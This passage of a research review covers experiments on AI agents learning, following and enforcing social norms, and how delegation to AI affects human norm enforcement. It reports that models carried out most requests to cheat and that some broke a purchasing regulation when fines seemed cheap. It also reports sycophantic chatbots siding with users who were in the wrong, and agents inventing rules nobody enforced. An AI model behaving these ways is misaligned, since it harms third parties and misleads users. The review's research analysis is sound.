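In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms while the learner watched. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or about four out of 13. For example, the learner concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% polluted. Nobody had ever done so, because the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty. The learner was also only 40% confident in a real norm, the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners, because the farmers had to chase the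 cleaners to pay them and often failed.

No agent in these experiments sanctions anyone. Sanctions would help with both mistakes, because they distinguish forbidden actions from those people simply happen not to take. Oldenburg and Tan leave sanctions out partly because designers can often build the motive to comply into a machine, and their learner has one.

### Whose word counts?

Language models start with a lot of knowledge about communities, so they might need less evidence. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) placed a language-model agent in a simulated farming village. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announced which fruit to harvest, and the agent had to discover which chieftain, if any, the villagers obeyed. In Hadfield's terms, it had to find the classification institution.

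The agent's normative module is an extra component that has the language model predict, for each possible action, whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise it. Each time a chieftain's verdict differs from the villagers', the module reduces the weight it gives that chieftain. If the weight halves each time, three disagreements leave the chieftain with an eighth of the original weight.

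When the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains, the agent with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time, while an agent without it often failed to settle on that fruit. When everyone ignored the village's only chieftain, five villagers were enough to make the agent with the module do the same, while the other agent often kept obeying. But the villagers made the norms fairly easy to learn, because when they criticised someone they could state the offence and even name the chieftain that person had disobeyed.

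### A debate that shuts out rule-breakers

Wynn and colleagues removed that help in experiments published in October 2026. Three AI models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two are established members that know the community's norm, and both run on GPT-5-nano. The third is a newcomer that doesn't know the norm, and it runs on Gemma-3 4B, a small model. If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the members share their reasoning, which makes its answers more accurate. If the message breaks the norm, they reply only "No response." The newcomer begins by watching and takes part more and more over the course of 50 questions.

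The 48 norms are deliberately silly. One requires a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, another requires messages to be under 30 words, and another replaces "and" with the invented word "drendal".

The simplest version of the newcomer just had transcripts of its last ten debates added to its instructions, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also largely failed to follow the norms in this set-up. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a newcomer needs a separate component for norms. But the newcomer's instructions didn't mention norms, and only told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage. The components they added came with prompts about imitating the members or finding a hidden rule, so some of the benefit may have come from those prompts.

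They tried four such modules, all of which use a language model to rewrite the newcomer's message before it is sent. In Direct Edit, the model gets some transcripts and matches the members' way of communicating. In Infer + Edit, it states the rule in a sentence or two and then applies it. The Contrastive module compares the members' exchanges with the newcomer's rejected messages. The Theory of Mind module keeps notes on what each member seems to believe the rule is.

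All of the modules helped, but by different amounts. Averaged across modules, messages followed the norm 69% of the time when Gemma 4 31B did the rewriting, and about 35% of the time with either of two weaker models. Direct Edit had the highest overall rate, 61%, while Infer + Edit ranged from 6% to 63% depending on the model. Messages followed rules about inserting a symbol or phrase most often, 61% of the time, but followed rules that required an exact count only 17% of the time. Some of those failures have little to do with norms, since a model can identify the rule correctly and still miscount.

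Other gaps are stranger. With Direct Edit, the model Qwen3 8B opened messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax", which is equally meaningless, only 2% of the time. With the Contrastive module, it followed a rule about including an asterisk 79% of the time but never followed one about a star emoji. Wynn and colleagues suggest that these gaps reflect how models break up text, or the templates they have learned. The emoji result may have a simpler explanation, because the module's rewriting prompt specified plain text with "no special characters".

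### Copying the habits along with the norm

A newcomer that follows a norm may have understood which behaviour the group enforces, or it may be copying everything it sees. To distinguish the two, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, such as using the word "velmish". The modules that followed the norm most reliably also copied the most habits. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the Theory of Mind module produced a rule that every message must contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". In another, the Contrastive module identified "velmish" as the rule and missed the actual norm.

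Many of the newcomers copied habits more often than they followed the norm, but this is less serious than it sounds because Wynn and colleagues counted a message as over-imitation if it contained any of the habits. If a newcomer followed the norm and copied each of three habits independently, each in 50% of messages, it would copy at least one habit in 87.5% of messages.

Copying a harmless habit can also be a sensible precaution when the penalty for missing the rule is exclusion. Wynn and colleagues therefore tested habits that used up a limited word count. They capped the newcomer's replies at 200 words, told both the newcomer and the module about the cap, and gave members long-winded habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or laying out twelve numbered steps. Preschoolers copy pointless actions less when copying wastes resources, but the models kept copying. Accuracy and norm-following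 both fell steeply in nearly every combination of module and model, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the best performer until then.

This is to be expected from Direct Edit, whose prompt asks for consistency with the members' style. The result is more informative for the Contrastive module, whose prompt asks for the smallest rule that explains why the members rejected some messages. The newcomer could have tested a habit by leaving it out and seeing whether the members still answered, but a newcomer that copies everything never gets that evidence.

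### Fifty hidden rules in a café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models in November 2026. A newcomer enters a simulated café, drawn as a grid, where several other agents know the norm. The newcomer has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a certain door. The 50 norms are again arbitrary and cover which areas agents may enter, when they may move, what shape a queue takes, and who may use which seats or doors. For instance, agents may have to queue in a zigzag or move only on even-numbered turns. Agents can physically break the norm, but a red X that everyone can see then appears on the offender.

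The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at each step it writes down what it believes the norm is. It then uses its last belief in new test episodes, some in the café and some in unfamiliar places such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues designed these episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success means completing the whole task without any violations. Task success ignores violations and gives half credit for reaching one of the two goals.

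| November 2026 results | Joint success, café | Joint success, new places | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human on each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

Four small open models scored between 0% and 4%. The three leading models were available by September 2026, and later models could do better.

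Most of the difficulty is in finding out what the norm is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56 points below perfect in the café, and telling it the norm recovered 47 of those points. Its performance also dropped only slightly when it applied what it had learned to new places.

The 88% human score counts only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If every person had an even chance of mastering a norm, at least one in a group of four would do so 94% of the time. The score shows that people can solve the tasks, which is all Li and colleagues wanted from it, but not that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

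Measuring violations alone would have been misleading too, because an agent can avoid most violations by staying still. Li and colleagues also trained simple reinforcement-learning agents on each norm separately. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one type of agent completed every task in the café. With the penalties, its task success dropped to 11% and it spent over half its steps waiting.

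### Learning the hard way

The models' stated beliefs improved most after the models broke the norm themselves, less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all after other agents behaved correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this belief, and nobody penalised them. The model gave up the belief only after it was penalised for a move of its own. Most human participants reported that they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

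This would be a serious weakness for an AI agent in a real community, because it would have to break a norm to learn it. But the set-up probably exaggerates the problem. The models saw only their ten most recent steps and up to five older ones that had brought a sanction, so by the end they could no longer see most of the 173 moves. The prompt also stated in words when the newcomer had received a sanction, whereas other agents' sanctions appeared only as marks in the picture.

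Training helped a little. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best method trained the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves were violations. It raised joint success from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 test episodes). The model got much better at the training exercises but still barely revised its beliefs after watching others. A larger model might respond differently.

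### Are the models only imitating?

Li and colleagues also tested imitation, and their result seems to contradict that of Wynn and colleagues. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never named the habit as the norm.

Differences between the two experiments could explain this. GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than the models in the debate, and Li and colleagues chose norms it had already mastered. Sanctions in the café were also easier to interpret, because a red X followed a single move, while "No response" in the debate followed a whole message, any feature of which might have been at fault. The café was harder in one respect, because every other agent shared the irrelevant habit. In the debate, a newcomer could have ruled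 out a habit by noticing that only one member had it.

GPT-5.6 Sol did not ignore the habit entirely either. It did worse on the two norms that forbade a particular door, and in one of these cases it took the other agents' pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way. Models also added rules when nobody had planted a distraction. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the real norm. In one case it described the queue correctly, then invented an exit route and several no-go areas. GPT-5.6 Sol classified these rules, so the percentage may not be exact, but Oldenburg and Tan's learner, which uses a completely different method, made the same kind of mistake. Strong models can evidently find the enforced rule among other regularities, but they are much worse at discarding the rest.

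### Following is not enforcing

Both sets of experiments score the newcomer only on following norms. In NormGym, it can only move in four directions or wait, so it cannot sanction anyone. In the debate, Wynn and colleagues check only whether its own messages comply. In the farming village, agents could criticise one another, but Sarkar and colleagues measured what the newcomer harvested. Yet Li and colleagues, summarising Hadfield's essay, count sanctioning others as part of an agent's normative competence.

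The closest thing to a test of enforcement is the training exercise in which Qwen3-VL-4B judged other agents' moves. Its accuracy on unfamiliar norms rose from 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, to 80%. An enforcer needs that skill, but also has to decide whether to object and how strongly. High compliance scores don't show how an agent would make those decisions. The Fijian villagers, for example, did not necessarily punish people who broke a norm they shared.

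## Could AI agents change how people enforce norms?

Ordinary people do much of the work of enforcing norms in any community. Customers leave a shop that cheats them, and firms avoid a partner who ignores court orders. In their 2026 essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that if AI agents take over these dealings and never refuse to do business with anyone, people will have less reason to comply.

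In the earlier example, a merchant gained 3 by cheating but lost 0.5 for each customer who left, so a boycott by all ten customers stopped the cheating. Now suppose some customers hand their shopping to agents that consider only price. With four such agents, six customers still leave, and the merchant breaks even. With five, the merchant loses only 2.5 and comes out ahead by cheating, even though the other five customers object as strongly as before and still leave.

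### The supplier that didn't pay its taxes

The retailer's agent from the earlier example may have thousands of suppliers to choose from, too many for people to check every choice. In another of the essay's scenarios, the agent learns that many people on social media accuse a long-standing supplier of not paying its taxes. In a second version, a lower court has found the supplier guilty, and in a third, the supplier has only expressed political support for not paying.

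The retailer's instructions cover none of this, so an agent that follows only those instructions keeps the supplier in all three cases. It may even give the supplier more business, since a firm that evades tax can charge less than honest rivals. A human buyer might drop the supplier after the court's ruling, wait for evidence after the accusations, and ignore the political opinion.

In the nearest measured case, the agent did know about the rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose among five toner cartridge suppliers. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, and only two suppliers had the relevant certificate. The cheaper of these charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800. Across different wordings of the rule and levels of enforcement, the models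 chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time.

Some models treated the penalty as a price. When the rule was a plain command with no mention of a fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only 34% of the time. The fine equals the price difference, so breaking the rule is cheaper on average unless an audit is certain. Five of the other models still complied every time. In this experiment the law specified which suppliers to avoid, whereas in the tax example the agent would have to recognize for itself a reason to refuse.

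### Partners that never walk away

Hadfield argues that people break more rules once AI agents replace those who would have sanctioned them. Experiments have tested parts of this substitution argument, but the full claim still rests on theory.

The closest evidence comes from *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025), in which 4,171 Americans played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Participants believed their partner was either a person or a bot, but every partner was a program. Some programs always cooperated, some always defected and some chose at random. Others played tit for tat, copying the participant's last move, so they answered each defection with another. Participants then played with a new, human partner.

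In the first of the two experiments, people took more advantage of a bot that always cooperated than of a supposed human who did the same. Playing with a bot also roughly halved their odds of cooperating with the new human partner. Someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time would do so about 42% of the time.

However, people whose first partner was a bot that always cooperated had nearly twice the odds of later cooperating with other people, compared with those whose first partner had chosen at random. After a partner that played tit for tat, the odds were about three times as high as after a random one, although the margins of error overlap. In tit for tat the victim retaliates, so the experiment provides little evidence about third-party punishment. Harrell and Traeger cite other experiments that are more relevant to it, in which people were less willing to punish an unfair person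 after dealing with an unfair algorithm. Those experiments did not include a fair algorithm for comparison, so the cause could have been the unfairness or just the fact of dealing with a machine.

Ao and Wu (2026) use a mathematical model to explore what might happen over a longer period in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. Some people in the model are selfish, while others, called conditional cooperators, want to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is. Everyone acts through an AI and chooses either a "moral" one that can only cooperate or one that leaves them free to defect. The other player can see this choice.

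In Ao and Wu's illustration, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators, who start as 40% of the population, also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation. Without AI, they don't trust strangers enough to cooperate, so everyone defects and earns 1. With AI, 70% of them choose the moral version of the AI. Leaving satisfaction aside, conditional cooperators then earn about 1.3 on average, and selfish people, who exploit the moral AI's users, earn about 2.1. Both groups are better off than without AI, but selfish people earn more, so selfishness spreads. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards one in six, where nobody uses moral AI.

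Ao and Wu then let people refuse a partner after seeing which AI the partner uses. In one stable outcome, everyone chooses the moral AI, refuses anyone who doesn't, and earns 3, but other stable outcomes still favour the selfish. The model therefore supports Hadfield's view that cooperation needs refusal to protect it, but also implies that being able to refuse may not be enough.

### Cheating through a machine

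Delegation can also weaken norms by making violations easier to commit. In the first of 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The share was about 75% when people had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll, about half when they had to choose the machine's training data, and only about 15% when they had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

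The figure for the dial is a strict measure because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, but the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead. A likely explanation is that the dial lets people profit from a lie without stating it explicitly.

In later experiments, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. They asked machines and human agents to cheat about equally often in the die game, and asked machines only slightly more often in a game about tax evasion. But human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though they earned more by obeying. Language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. This matters for enforcement because an employee who refuses to falsify a report stops a violation that outsiders may never see, and a firm loses that check if it replaces the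 employee with a compliant agent.

The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness was much less effective for most models.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated in a game about averting a shared loss, so delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. People also don't seem to punish others for delegating. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous to an AI when the other player had chosen to delegate to it as when it had replaced that player at random.

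### Chatbots that take the user's side

How well sanctions work also depends on how people respond to them. Criticism works partly through guilt, which moves people to apologise and make amends. A chatbot that tells them they did nothing wrong may undo this effect.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people then discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot didn't. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects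 were larger when people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict, and did not depend on whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

In a 2025 preprint of the work, Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often. Participants still trusted the flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again, which gives companies little reason to change it. The experiments measured people's intentions shortly after one exchange, and they compared two kinds of chatbot rather than a chatbot and a friend. A loyal friend might flatter just as much, though friends sometimes know the other person and have to keep getting along with both people.

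### Should agents punish?

Hadfield and her co-authors want AI agents to take part in third-party punishment, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. If the merchant's customers shopped through such agents, cheating would again drive away all ten.

Some experiments suggest that agents should at least not let people take advantage of them. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, which involved 1,152 people, AI agents with a fair persona drew as much cooperation as humans did, but agents with a selfish or a cooperative persona did not. Agents can also help by changing who interacts with whom. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports that cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% with bots that intervened in people's choice of partners.

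But punishment also destroys value. In the simulation in *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024), adding more outside bots that altered players' payoffs increased cooperation but left the players worse off overall. People also may not welcome such bots. According to *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, bots that help and punish gain less trust than people who do the same.

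It is also unclear how language models would punish if nobody told them how. *Outraged AI* (2025) made them the onlooker in the third-party punishment game and concluded that they give emotion priority over cost. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o agents joined an institution that punished free riders, while agents built on reasoning models chose one without enforcement and exploited it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting agents punish one another did not increase cooperation, whatever the model size.

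### Whom could an agent ask?

To decide whether to refuse a supplier, an agent needs criteria for which behaviour justifies refusal. Hadfield and her co-authors propose Model Specification Institutions, which would act as classification institutions for AI. Citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries, chosen by democratic procedures rather than by AI developers, would write down what a community expects of agents and produce examples for training them. Agents could also query the institution during a task when a case is unclear. The institution could put the question to a human jury, or return a prediction of the jury's verdict and regularly check its predictions against real cases.

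In the tax example, a state-run institution could confirm whether a valid court judgment exists. A retailers' association could set up a voluntary institution for its members and rule that agents must ignore suppliers' politics. The accusations on social media would still be the hard case, and a jury might tell the agent to wait.

Reputation networks, like the ratings on shopping sites, would record how firms and agents behave over time so that others could avoid those with a bad record. Such networks work for people, but *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* found that people help less when a network includes bots, and are less likely to reward a good reputation in a bot than in a person. A good reputation may therefore be a weaker incentive for whoever runs an agent.

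A reputation is also useless if an agent can return under a new name. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, therefore calls for registers of the most advanced models and of autonomous agents. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they built and tested a model and what risks they know of. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, just as employers do for hiring someone without the right to work. Suspending a model's registration would shut it out of the market. Hadfield also wants standards for agents, such as an "Agent ID", which, according to AI Frontiers, would make agents accountable to legal and financial systems. With a register, enforcers could identify the model or agent to sanction, but they would still have to decide which behavior deserves a sanction.

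### Shared mistakes and borrowed manners

All of this makes enforcement stronger, which is good only if the norms are good. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the example of cultures that punish breaches of sexual purity. Choosing an institution's members democratically offers some protection, but a trade association has its own interests and could use its members' agents to shut out a competitor.

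Mistakes could also do more damage if many agents make the same ones. Suppose 100 retailers each have a 10% chance of wrongly dropping an honest supplier. If they judge independently, the supplier loses about ten customers and survives. If they all use one model that always makes the same judgment, the supplier has a 10% chance of losing all 100 and otherwise loses none. Copies of a model don't always agree, as Gemini's 34% shows, but some pressures affect different models in the same way. When an employee cited an urgent deadline and enforcement was weak, ten of the twelve models that Okamoto and colleagues tested never chose a certified supplier. A shared institution could correct an error for every agent at once, but its own errors would also reach every agent.

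The café experiments add to this concern, because even the best models inferred rules that nobody enforced. Obeying an imaginary rule mostly inconveniences the agent and its user, but enforcing one harms other people. This is a good reason to let agents refuse business only on clear grounds, such as a court judgment, and have them refer other cases to a person. Hadfield and her co-authors already want agents to be able to tell their users what sanctions or approval a choice may bring.

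Keeping agents out of party politics, as Hadfield and her co-authors want, is also hard. In one of their examples, a supplier's salesperson sends insulting emails. One community might want an agent to drop the supplier for insults about a racial group but not for insults about a political party. Another might consider a salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business. In a town that boycotts supporters of one party, an agent that learned from the sanctions it saw would join the boycott unless a written limit prevented it.

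Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that models able to pick up a group's unspoken conventions could make deceptive conformity and manipulation easier in online groups. A fraudster's agent might adopt a forum's jokes and manners, gain its members' trust and then cheat them. Registration would help where people check identities, because an agent couldn't pass the check just by fitting in, but many online groups accept anonymous members.
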